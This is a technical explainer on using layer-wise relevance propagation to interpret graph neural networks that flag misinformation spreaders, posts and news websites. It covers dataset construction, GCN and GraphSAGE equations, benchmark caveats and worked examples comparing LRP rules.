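# Layer-wise relevance propagation on graph neural networks that classify accounts and posts in misinformation networks

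## What does a graph neural network predict in a misinformation network?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a neural network's output by taking the score the network computed for one class, such as "this account spreads false news", and dividing it among the inputs that produced it. In a graph neural network (GNN), those inputs include the accounts and posts around the one being classified, so LRP can assign a number to each neighbour's contribution. As of December 2026, no published study seems to run LRP on a model that labels single accounts or posts in a real misinformation network. The evidence comes from studies that match only part of that description, so it matters what each model predicts and from what kind of graph.

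Misinformation here means false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. *MuMiN* (Nielsen and McConville, 2022) uses this definition and treats disinformation, which is deliberate, as a subcategory.

### From a platform to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. Researchers decide what the nodes represent on a social media platform, and their choices differ. MuMiN, a dataset built from Twitter data and fact-checkers' verdicts, has separate nodes for claims, tweets, replies, users, articles, images and hashtags. Its edges have different types, which show, for example, that a user *posted* a tweet, that a user *follows* or *mentions* another user, that a reply *is a reply to* a tweet, or that a tweet *discusses* a claim. The largest version holds 12,914 claims, about 21.6 million tweets and almost two million users, in 41 languages.

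Other graphs contain only accounts. *SCARLET* (Rath, Morales and Srivastava, 2021) joins accounts by who follows whom, and *SMSD* (Siddique, Bewong and colleagues, 2026) joins them by retweets, replies and mentions. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) uses news websites as nodes instead of accounts, and joins two websites when the same Telegram chats share both more often than expected by chance.

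If account A posts a false story, B reposts it, and C follows B, a graph in the style of MuMiN would have nodes for the three accounts and for the post. A graph of accounts alone would be a chain, A–B–C, and any information the modeller wanted to keep about the posts would have to go into each node's features, which are a list of numbers. In SCARLET these include the account's age, its number of tweets, whether Twitter had verified it, and the share of its tweets that cite an outside source. When the nodes are posts or articles, the features usually encode the text.

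Edges can be wrong or missing. Nielsen and McConville automatically linked tweets to claims with similar wording, and offer three versions of the dataset with stricter or looser similarity thresholds. The loosest version is the largest and has the most erroneous links. They also sampled the network around each tweet, including, for example, 100 of its author's followers. A follower outside the sample cannot influence the model's prediction or appear in an explanation of it.

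### Accounts, posts and whole reply trees

One task is to predict whether an account will spread a false item. Rath and colleagues took ten news events from an Indian fact-checking site and collected the accounts that had retweeted the false story or its refutation, along with their followers and the accounts they followed. Their model, SCARLET, sorts accounts into three groups: those likely to spread the false item, those likely to spread the refutation, and those likely to spread neither. On the networks around the false stories, its accuracy was 87.6 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for a plain graph convolutional network and 51.6 percent for a support vector machine, which used only the account's own features. The classes were equal in size, so 51.6 percent is close to guessing.

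This gain from the network is very large, but part of it may be an artefact of how Rath and colleagues built the graphs. They built each one outward from the known spreaders, so a non-spreader is included only because of a tie to a spreader, and most of its other ties are missing. A model could use that difference to classify accounts without learning anything about trust or persuasion.

The label "spreader" can also mean two rather different things, and the meaning that includes debunkers is easier to predict. The usual rule calls an account a spreader if more than half of its posts concern false claims, which includes people who share a claim to debunk it. Under this rule, 8,420 of the 24,340 accounts that Siddique and colleagues studied, all of which had discussed COVID-19 claims on Twitter, were spreaders. When they instead used a language model to estimate whether each post supported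 the claim, the number fell to 5,795. The F1 score of their model for predicting spreaders, which combines the share of flagged accounts that are spreaders with the share of spreaders that are flagged, fell from 0.84 to 0.76. The score of an earlier system, CounterSpread, fell from 0.78 to 0.51.

Another task is predicting whether a post or article is false. MuMiN offers two versions, one for claim nodes and one for tweet nodes, and both proved hard. On the largest dataset, a GNN reached an F1 score of 61.5 percent for tweets, compared with 52.8 for a text-only model and 48.9 for always guessing the majority class. These scores weight the two classes equally because about 95 percent of the claims are misinformation. For claims, the GNN led by only two points, 59.8 to 57.9, and on the smallest dataset the text-only model scored higher. Nielsen and McConville had placed different events in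 the training and test sets. When they split the tweets at random instead, the GNN's score on the medium dataset rose from 54.1 to 89.5 percent, presumably because it could recognise events from training. When a paper in this field reports high accuracy, it is worth checking how the data was split.

Keßler and colleagues also perform this task with a model that labels each website, a node in the graph, as unreliable, questionable or reliable. *FANG* (Nguyen and Nakov, 2020) similarly took a graph model for detecting fake news and reused it to predict how factual a news outlet's reporting is.

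Predicting a label for one account, post or website is node classification. Much of the literature instead does graph classification, which gives a single label to a whole graph. *Graph Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Fake News Detection* (2020) defines this task formally. Each news item $i$ is a graph $G_i$ containing all the tweets and retweets about it, with a label $y_i$ of real or fake, and the goal is a function from graphs to labels. A well-known example is Bi-GCN, from *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (Bian, Xiao and colleagues, 2020). It takes a tree made up of a source post and its replies and reposts, passes information down the tree in one network and up the tree in another, averages the results over all nodes, and assigns the thread one label. On two of the paper's Twitter datasets, that label is non-rumour, true rumour,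 false rumour or unverified rumour.

An explanation has to match what the network labels. For a node classifier, it should identify which neighbours made an account look like a spreader, while for Bi-GCN, which labels whole threads and not their participants, it should identify which replies made the thread look like a false rumour. The architecture alone does not always determine which kind of explanation applies. SMSD averages over everything within three steps of an account, much as Bi-GCN averages over a thread, but it labels only that account.

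### What happens in a layer

Each layer of a GNN updates the representation of every node in two steps. It first aggregates the neighbours' current representations, merging them into one list of numbers by a sum, mean, maximum or weighted average. It then combines the result with the node's own representation, multiplies by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The next layer repeats this with the updated representations.

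The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, does both at once by treating each node as its own neighbour. Its rule is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

The matrix $H^{(l)}$ has one row per node, holding that node's representation at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ is the table of input features. $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, plus a 1 on the diagonal for each node's link to itself. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix of the number of links each node has, its self-link included. $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node $i$ the rule becomes

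$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

where $j$ runs over $i$ and its neighbours, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their numbers of links.

The chain of accounts A–B–C shows how far information travels. Each account has one feature, equal to 1 if the account has written false posts before and 0 otherwise. A has the value 1, and B and C have 0. For simplicity, all learned weights equal 1. Counting self-links, A and C have two links each and B has three.

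In the first layer, B receives A's feature with weight $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 3}$, which is about 0.41. C stays at 0 because it receives only from B and itself, and both started at 0. In the second layer, C receives B's new value with the same weight and ends with $0.41 \times 0.41$, or about one sixth. A's history therefore accounts for all of C's score, even though no edge connects them. In general, as Kipf and Welling point out, $k$ layers let a node draw on nodes up to $k$ steps away.

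A GCN's normalisation weakens whatever passes through a popular account, regardless of the account's real influence on its followers. If B had a thousand more followers, its number of links would rise to 1,003, and A's contribution to C would fall from 1/6 to 1/2006.

Other GNNs change the aggregation step. GraphSAGE takes the mean of a sample of neighbours and keeps the node's own features separate before combining the two. A graph attention network (GAT) computes a weight for each neighbour from the features of both nodes. Both still use repeated layers, and most models in this field have only two or three. Nielsen and McConville found that adding more layers made their results worse, which they attributed to "oversmoothing", in which repeated averaging makes the nodes' representations more and more alike. Even two layers can combine information from many nodes. In the website network of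 Keßler and colleagues, the average node has 153 neighbours, each with many neighbours of its own, so a person could not tell by inspection which nodes had determined a label.

The last layer of a node classifier gives each node one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. LRP later divides a logit among the model's inputs.

### Training when only a few nodes have labels

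Fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what circulates, so most nodes in a misinformation graph have no verdict. A GCN can train on such a graph directly. It computes probabilities for all nodes, but the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, counts only the labelled ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in \text{labelled}} \;\sum_{c} Y_{ic}\,\ln Z_{ic}$$

$Y_{ic}$ is 1 if node $i$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $Z_{ic}$ is the model's predicted probability for that class. The loss is small when the labelled nodes get high probabilities for their true classes. Unlabelled nodes do not appear in the sum, but their features still affect what the model learns because it uses them to predict the classes of labelled neighbours. Every node uses the same weight matrices, so the trained model can then label the unlabelled nodes.

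The method can work with very few labels. Kipf and Welling tested it on scientific papers linked by citations, with 20 labelled papers per class, or 60 labels for the 19,717 papers in the Pubmed dataset. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 80 percent accuracy for a two-layer GCN and 56 percent for a two-layer network that ignores the edges. Citations suit the method because papers tend to cite others on the same subject. These results don't show whether follows and reposts carry as much information about truth.

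### How much do the connections help?

The broadest recent comparison, *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (Kuntur, Krzywda and colleagues, April 2026), tests well-established GNNs against logistic regression, a support vector machine and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that processes each text separately. It uses seven datasets in English, Polish and Indonesian. Every model got the same features, up to 5,000 word frequencies with more weight given to rarer words.

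Each node in these graphs is a text, linked to the two or five texts with the most similar wording. The task is node classification, but the graphs contain no accounts, follows or reposts, so an explanation of such a model would point to similar texts rather than people.

| Dataset | Texts | MLP, F1 (%) | Best GNN, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLICK-ID (Indonesian clickbait headlines) | 15,000 | 57.0 ± 24.9 | 69.5 ± 1.9 (GAT) |
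| COVID-19 | 10,000 | 74.9 ± 32.8 | 90.5 ± 0.8 (GraphSAGE) |
| FakeNewsNet | 23,900 | 66.4 ± 28.8 | 79.1 ± 1.7 (ChebNet) |
| Kaggle ISOT | 44,900 | 73.2 ± 32.0 | 96.8 ± 0.2 (GraphSAGE) |
| LIAR (short political claims) | 12,800 | 48.1 ± 19.6 | 59.2 ± 5.8 (GCN) |
| MIPD (Polish news) | 13,000 | 68.5 ± 30.0 | 88.6 ± 0.5 (ChebNet) |
| WELFake | 72,000 | 66.8 ± 29.1 | 91.9 ± 0.2 (GraphSAGE) |

ChebNet is an older relative of the GCN in which a single layer can draw on nodes several steps away. The best GNN beat the MLP on every dataset, by between 11 and 25 points. Reducing the training share from 30 to 10 percent lowered its accuracy by less than five points on every dataset. The GNNs were not prohibitively slow. On the Kaggle data, Kuntur and colleagues measured 11 milliseconds for GraphSAGE and 14 for the MLP, although on the Polish news ChebNet took 21 milliseconds and the MLP 12.

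The standard deviations over repeated runs, given after the ± signs, are a reason for caution. They range from 17 to 33 points for the non-graph models but never exceed six for the GNNs. Logistic regression on fixed word frequencies normally gives nearly the same answer each time, so a spread of 30 points suggests that some runs failed or that the averages mix very different settings. In either case, the baselines look weaker than they are. The table also reports the best of several GNNs for each dataset. It is fair to conclude that the old GNNs still work well on these texts, but the size of their lead is much less certain.

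Two studies with real sharing data found a smaller benefit. Keßler and colleagues gave GNNs and an MLP identical features of 6,106 news websites. GraphSAGE classified 63 percent of the test websites correctly and the MLP 55 percent. When the features described only how links spread, without any text, the figures were 53 and 47 percent. The test set had 1,222 websites, so the eight-point gap is unlikely to be luck, but the two-point leads of the GCN and the GAT over the MLP on the full features could be. Reliable websites have only a weak tendency to appear in the same chats as each other. Averaging the neighbours' reliability gave 38 percent, compared with 36 percent for random guessing, so the gain came from combining the network with the features.

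In *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, Karn and Jensen (2025) found almost no benefit from using the graph's edges. They studied graph classification on GossipCop and PolitiFact, two of the most popular fake news datasets, where each graph is a news article with the posts that spread it. Their results table for GossipCop lists 91.2 percent accuracy for the GCN and 90.8 for an MLP that averages the node features and ignores the edges, although their text gives the MLP 93.9, which would put it ahead of the GCN. When they rewired the edges at random, accuracy on GossipCop stayed above 90 percent. The reason seems to be that more than three quarters of the nodes are one step from the article, which leaves little structure to learn from. On artificial graphs where the features were noise and only the structure differed between classes, the GNNs easily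 outperformed the MLP.

If a GNN performs just as well with the graph's edges scrambled, identifying the most important edges explains little about how it detects fake news. Researchers should therefore check that a GNN's performance depends on the graph before trying to explain its predictions.

### Why ask which neighbours drove a label?

*GNNExplainer* (2019), which introduced one of the first explanation methods for GNNs, says that explanations can increase trust in a model, make decisions more transparent where fairness or safety is at stake, and help developers find systematic mistakes before they deploy it. For example, in a misinformation network, a model trained with the more-than-half rule might wrongly flag an account because it sits among debunkers. A model trained on a graph like SCARLET's might flag accounts for having many recorded ties, which would reflect how the data were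 collected rather than how the accounts behave.

Labelling an account also affects the person behind it. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano, 2026) notes that platforms mostly act after a false post has circulated, and proposes ranking risky accounts in advance so that moderators can watch them. It explains the rankings by each account's own habits, such as how often it reshares. With a GNN, the evidence against an account may come entirely from what other people did, as the evidence against C came from A's history, and a moderator would surely want to know that before acting on the label.

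Some researchers hope to learn about the world as well as the model. In *What Will Make Misinformation Spread*, Bo, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a GNN to predict the spread of misinformation, then explained the model to find out which factors make misinformation spread. This is more ambitious than explaining the model alone, because a model can predict well from signals that don't cause the spread.

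Besides LRP, several other methods can explain a graph neural network's predictions. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes saliency as the absolute value of the gradient of the model's output with respect to each input feature, which measures how much a tiny change in that feature would affect the output. Integrated gradients adds up such gradients, with their signs, along a straight path from a neutral baseline input, often all zeros, to the actual input. Grad-CAM weights each hidden feature by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, then sums the weighted features at each node. GNNExplainer searches for a small set of edges and features that preserves the prediction, by learning how much it can reduce the weight of the rest.

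*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) classifies LRP as a decomposition method, separate from saliency, integrated gradients and GNNExplainer. LRP divides the logit into shares and redistributes them backward through the layers, without perturbing the graph or measuring how the score would respond to a small change.

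## How does LRP pass a node's score back to its neighbours?

After a trained network makes a prediction, LRP works backward from one output. It divides the output's value among the neurons in the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below it, until the whole amount has been divided among the inputs. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the inputs are pixels and the result is a heatmap. Graphs are harder because every layer mixes the features of different nodes.

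### Dividing a score in an ordinary network

A neuron $k$ in an ordinary network multiplies each input $a_j$ by a weight $w_{jk}$, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Suppose the neuron has already received relevance $R_k$ from the layer above. The simplest way to pass it on gives each input a share in proportion to its product:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j\,w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,w_{j'k}}\;R_k$$

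Under the basic rule, LRP-0, an input that feeds several neurons receives a share of each neuron's relevance, and its own relevance is the sum of those shares.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs. One is the number of flagged posts an account has shared, here 3, with weight 1. The other is the number of corrections it has shared, here 2, with weight −1. The neuron's output is 1. If its relevance is also 1, LRP assigns 3 to the flagged posts and −2 to the corrections, where the negative sign marks evidence against the class.

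The two shares add up to 1, the relevance that the neuron started with. When this holds at every neuron, the total stays the same from layer to layer. This property is called conservation. Bach and colleagues build their definition of LRP on it, but they also show that it guarantees very little, since many bad explanations satisfy it too. For example, dividing the relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each product would give the flagged posts 0.6 and the corrections 0.4. The total would still be 1, but the corrections would appear to support the label that they worked against.

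Most trained networks also add a constant, the bias, at each neuron. If the neuron above had a bias of 1, its output would be 2. Starting from a relevance of 2, the flagged posts would still get 3 and the corrections −2, and the remaining 1 would go to the bias. In general the inputs together receive

$$R_k\left(1 - \frac{b_k}{z_k}\right)$$

where $b_k$ is the bias and $z_k$ is the neuron's total before the nonlinear function, bias included. When the neuron is active, a positive bias takes relevance away from the inputs and a negative one hands them more than the neuron had. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the missing amount over the inputs if necessary. That repairs the total, but it credits the inputs with something they did not supply. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, accordingly write conservation with an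 "approximately equal" sign.

### The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules

The basic rule divides by a number that can be very close to zero. The epsilon rule adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j\,w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\;R_k$$

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the neuron with 3 flagged posts and 2 corrections passes 2 back to the flagged posts and −1.33 to the corrections. The total is 0.67, so a third of the relevance is lost. A neuron with an output of 100 would lose only half a percent. The rule therefore mostly reduces the relevance passed back by neurons whose evidence is weak or nearly cancels out. Samek and colleagues consider this a benefit because it removes noise from the explanation.

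The gamma rule favours positive evidence by replacing each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma \max(0, w)$, which increases positive weights and leaves negative ones unchanged. With $\gamma = 1$, the flagged posts count as 6 instead of 3, the corrections still count as −2, and the shares become 6/4 and −2/4, or 1.5 and −0.5. The shares still add up to 1, but both are smaller in magnitude than before. The Julia-XAI software documentation, *LRP Rule Overview*, gives 0.25 as the default for $\gamma$.

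The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative products separately:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k})^+} \;-\; \beta\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^-}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k})^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The plus sign keeps only positive products and the minus sign only negative ones. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which are Julia-XAI's defaults, the flagged posts receive 2 and the corrections −1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, often called the z⁺ rule, the flagged posts receive the whole score. The gamma rule approaches the z⁺ rule as $\gamma$ grows. Bach and colleagues added the two terms instead of subtracting the second, with $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so today's $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ is written as $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ in their 2015 paper.

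If a neuron has no negative products, the rule's second fraction is zero divided by zero. Software that treats this fraction as zero will, with $\alpha = 2$, pass on twice the relevance the neuron received.

For image networks, Samek and colleagues advise using the basic rule only near the output, the epsilon rule in the upper layers, and gamma or alpha-beta in the convolutional layers below. They limit the basic rule because it closely follows the gradient, which becomes erratic, or "shattered", in deep networks. Most GNNs in this field have only two or three layers, so the advice may not apply to them.

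In one direct comparison on graphs, however, alpha-beta did worse than the epsilon and gamma rules. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, planted known signals in artificial gene networks and trained GNNs to classify whole graphs. When the signal covered a hub, a pathway or a cascade of genes, the epsilon and gamma rules always ranked a signal node first and put about 93 to 98 percent of the relevance on signal nodes. Alpha-beta and z⁺ ranked a signal node first only 60 to 64 percent of the time and put 55 to 67 percent of the relevance on signal nodes. When a single gene carried the signal, all the rules did poorly, putting 17 to 23 percent of the relevance on that gene. The classifier was only about 80 percent accurate there, so the explanations may have reflected a model that had partly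 missed the signal. Elsewhere in the same paper, when a classifier had perfect accuracy on the single-gene task, the epsilon rule ranked the right gene first 70 percent of the time.

### When LRP is the same as gradient times input

The basic rule often gives the same answer as a simpler calculation, in which one takes the gradient of the score with respect to each input and multiplies it by the input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, proved this for networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. The argument is short. Write each neuron's relevance as its activation times some factor, $R_k = a_k c_k$. At the output the factor is 1, because the relevance there is the output itself. Without biases, the denominator of the basic rule is simply $a_k$ for any active neuron, and it cancels:

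$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,w_{jk}}{a_k}\;a_k c_k = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\,c_k$$

The sum on the right is the gradient given by the chain rule, because an active ReLU has slope 1. An inactive ReLU outputs 0 and passes nothing back in either LRP or the gradient calculation. So $c_j$ is the gradient at every layer, and the relevance of an input is the input times its gradient.

The equality still holds with biases as long as the denominator includes them. But the sum of the input relevances then differs from the score by the relevance assigned to the biases.

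Bach and colleagues introduced the epsilon rule because a tiny denominator could make relevances explode. In a ReLU network the denominators cancel, so a tiny one can cause numerical problems during the calculation but doesn't make the exact relevances explode. For this reason, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the basic rule as gradient times input, which involves no fractions and so needs no arbitrary $\epsilon$.

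For other nonlinear functions, the two methods give different results. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the epsilon rule still multiplies the input by a kind of gradient, but uses the ratio of a neuron's output to its input in place of the slope. For a neuron that applies tanh to an input of 2, the slope is about 0.07 and the ratio is about 0.48. The neuron is nearly saturated, so a small change in its input would hardly change its output, yet LRP passes a good deal of relevance through it.

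Comparing LRP with gradient times input on a bias-free ReLU network is informative only if LRP uses the gamma rule, the alpha-beta rule or an $\epsilon$ large enough to affect the scores noticeably, because otherwise the two methods are equivalent.

### From one node's logit to its neighbours

To derive the rule for a GCN, it helps to write its aggregate and combine steps for single features:

$$z_{im} = \sum_j a_{ij}\,h_{jm}, \qquad h'_{ik} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_m z_{im}\,w_{mk}\right)$$

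Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight of the link from $j$ to $i$, $z_{im}$ is feature $m$ of node $i$ after aggregation, and $h'_{ik}$ is feature $k$ of its next representation. The last layer leaves out the ReLU.

To explain why the model labelled account $t$ a spreader, LRP first sets the relevance of $t$'s "spreader" logit to the logit's value. It sets the relevance of every other logit, for $t$ and for all other accounts, to zero. If the model classified whole graphs instead of nodes, LRP would first have to divide the graph's single logit among all the pooled nodes.

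LRP then undoes the combine step. Each aggregated feature gets a share of the relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R(z_{im}) = \sum_k \frac{z_{im}\,w_{mk}}{\sum_{m'} z_{im'}\,w_{m'k}}\;R(h'_{ik})$$

Next it undoes the aggregation, dividing the relevance of each aggregated feature among the nodes that supplied it:

$$R(h_{jm}) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}\,h_{jm}}{z_{im}}\;R(z_{im})$$

The sum runs over all nodes $i$ that received something from $j$. Putting one formula into the other cancels $z_{im}$ and leaves a single rule:

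$$R(h_{jm}) = \sum_i \sum_k \frac{a_{ij}\,h_{jm}\,w_{mk}}{\sum_{j'}\sum_{m'} a_{ij'}\,h_{j'm'}\,w_{m'k}}\;R(h'_{ik})$$

LRP passes a node's score back to its neighbours using the basic rule, with the product $a_{ij} w_{mk}$ of link strength and feature weight in place of an ordinary weight. A neighbour receives a lot of relevance if the node is itself relevant, the link between them is strong, and the neighbour has a large value for a feature that the model weighs heavily. Repeating the rule back to the first layer gives the relevance of every input feature of every node, and adding up the relevance of a node's features gives the relevance of the node.

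*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule with the gamma adjustment, which replaces each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma\max(0,w)$ in both numerator and denominator. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) writes the adjustment the same way, as a modified weight matrix. Schnake and colleagues also compute relevance separately for each walk by which information reached the node. Summing the relevance of all walks that begin at a given node gives that node's relevance.

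The one-step and two-step versions can give different results when input features, such as text embeddings, have negative values. Two neighbours can then cancel each other in an aggregated feature. For that feature, the two-step version divides zero by zero, and a stabilising $\epsilon$ turns the result into zero for both neighbours. The one-step version still gives each neighbour its own positive or negative share.

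LRP should start from the logit rather than the probability, and Shrikumar and colleagues show why with a small example. A model adds two inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If the first input is 100 and the other is 0, the first contributes 0.5 to the output. If both are 100, each contributes only 0.25, because one input was already enough to bring the output to almost 1. The first input's contribution to the logit, which is the sum before the sigmoid, is 100 in both cases. Similarly, if LRP started from the probability, each of an account's suspicious neighbours would look less important the more of them there were.

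A feature that raises the logits of all classes equally has no effect on the probabilities, but LRP on one logit still gives it relevance. In a model like SCARLET, which sorts accounts into three classes, general activity on the platform might raise all three logits. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting from each weight in the last layer its average over the classes. This leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged and removes from the explanation any contribution that is equal for all classes.

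### Four accounts

In an example with four accounts, A, B, C and D, a two-layer GNN scores A as a possible spreader. Information flows from D to B and from B and C to A, for instance because B follows D and A follows B and C. Each account also receives information from itself. The two features of each account are the number of flagged posts and the number of corrections it has shared. Their values are (0, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B, (2, 1) for C and (2, 0) for D. All links have weight 1, and there are no biases.

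The first layer adds up the flagged posts an account receives, subtracts the corrections and applies ReLU. A receives 3 flagged posts and 2 corrections from itself, B and C, so its first-layer value is 1. This is the neuron from the earlier example. B receives 3 flagged posts from itself and D and no corrections, so its value is 3. C receives 2 flagged posts and 1 correction, all from itself, so its value is 1. The second layer adds up the values that reach A, so A's logit is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.

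LRP traces the logit back along the same connections. The logit of 5 is the sum of 1 from A, 3 from B and 1 from C, so these are the accounts' relevances in the first layer. LRP then divides each relevance among the accounts that contributed to it. A's 1 is the sum of −1 from A itself (its correction), +1 from B and +1 from C (+2 − 1). B's 3 is the sum of 1 from B itself and 2 from D. C's 1 comes entirely from C.

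| Account | Via A's first-layer value | Via B's | Via C's | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The relevances add up to 5. A's own behaviour counted against the label, and the three other accounts contributed equally, including D, which has no direct link to A. Gradient times input gives the same numbers. For example, D's flagged posts reach A's logit by one route with a gradient of 1, so their relevance is 1 × 2 = 2.

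An account's total can hide contributions that offset each other. C's 2 is the sum of +4 for its flagged posts and −2 for its correction. Both figures count C's features twice, because those features reach A's logit through A's first-layer value and through C's own. A moderator who saw only the total would not know that C had shared a correction.

In the totals, LRP also credits the account where a feature originated, not the accounts that passed it on. All of D's influence went through B, but B's share falls from 3 of the 5 units in the first layer to 2 at the input. In the earlier chain A–B–C, LRP assigns C's entire score to A and nothing to B, although A's history could reach C only through B.

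Biases would also leave a gap between the accounts' total relevance and the logit. If the first layer added 1 at every node, the values for A, B and C would rise to 2, 4 and 2, and the logit would rise to 8. The accounts' relevances would stay as they are in the table, adding up to 5. The other 3 would come from the biases and could not be attributed to any account.

### What changes with another rule

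With $\gamma = 1$ in the first layer, flagged posts count double and corrections count as before. The contributions to A's first-layer value become −1 from A, 2 from B and 4 − 1 = 3 from C, which add up to 4, so its relevance of 1 splits into −0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The shares that pass through B's and C's values don't change. The totals are −0.25 for A, 1.5 for B, 1.75 for C and 2 for D. They still add up to 5, but B, C and D are no longer tied.

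The gamma rule moves C ahead of B because C has both flagged posts and a correction. Under the basic rule they tie, since C's two flagged posts minus its one correction count as much as B's single flagged post. The gamma rule increases the contribution of the two flagged posts but not that of the correction. Other rules break the tie differently. The table applies each rule to the first layer only.

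| Rule in the first layer | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | −0.67 | 1.52 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 3.90 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 0.25$ | −0.57 | 1.71 | 1.86 | 2 | 5 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | −0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 0 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | −0.5 | 2.67 | 1.83 | 4 | 8 |
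| w² | 0.33 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 5 |

The epsilon rule puts B ahead of C because it takes more from A's and C's small first-layer values than from B's larger one. An $\epsilon$ of 0.5 is far larger than usual, and with a value like 0.0001 the accounts would be practically tied again. The total is 8 because of the trap described above. B's first-layer value has no negative contributions, so its relevance doubles from 3 to 6. The last row uses a rule that Samek and colleagues list for first layers with real-valued inputs. This rule splits relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the feature values, so A gets positive relevance for a correction.

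To check which rule is right, one can set an account's features to zero and run the model again. The logit falls from 5 to 3 without B's features, and does the same without C's or D's. It rises to 6 without A's. These changes match the basic rule's scores exactly. But when B's and C's features are both set to zero, the logit falls by 3, while the basic rule predicts a fall of 4, because A's first-layer value would be −1 and ReLU turns it into 0. The gamma rule is closer here, with 1.5 + 1.75 = 3.25, though it is less accurate for the single removals. The basic rule is accurate as long as no neuron switches off, but no division of the score into four fixed numbers can be accurate for every combination of accounts.

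A statement such as "C mattered more than B" is therefore incomplete without the rule and its settings. Ties and near-ties are especially fragile.

Schnake and colleagues describe a way to compute the gamma rule with the automatic differentiation that every deep learning library provides, so programmers don't have to code all these fractions. At each layer, the program computes a second total with the modified weights, multiplies it by the ratio of the true output to that total, and treats the ratio as a constant during differentiation. The prediction stays the same, but the gradient changes. For A's first-layer value, the modified total is 4 and the true output is 1, so the ratio is 1/4. Multiplying the gradient by the input then gives C a share of 3/4, as before. One such backward pass gives the relevance of every node, so LRP takes little compute even on large graphs.

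### GraphSAGE, GIN and graphs with several kinds of links

The same reasoning covers other GNNs. Schnake and colleagues list GraphSAGE with mean aggregation among the models that their rules fit. A GraphSAGE layer has one weight matrix for the node itself and another for its neighbours:

$$h'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(h_i\,W_{\text{self}} + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j} h_j\,W_{\text{nb}}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of neighbours. LRP divides the relevance between the two branches in proportion to what each contributed, and then divides the neighbours' part among them, each with link weight $1/n_i$. If A's second layer worked like this with all weights equal to 1, its logit would be 1 from A plus the mean of 3 and 1, which makes 3. A's own value would receive 1, B's 1.5 and C's 0.5. Eight more neighbours with a value of 0 would lower the mean to 0.4 and raise A's own fraction of the score from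 a third to about 70 percent, although nothing about A had changed. If the model samples its neighbours, LRP has to use the same sample as the prediction did, and neighbours outside it get no relevance.

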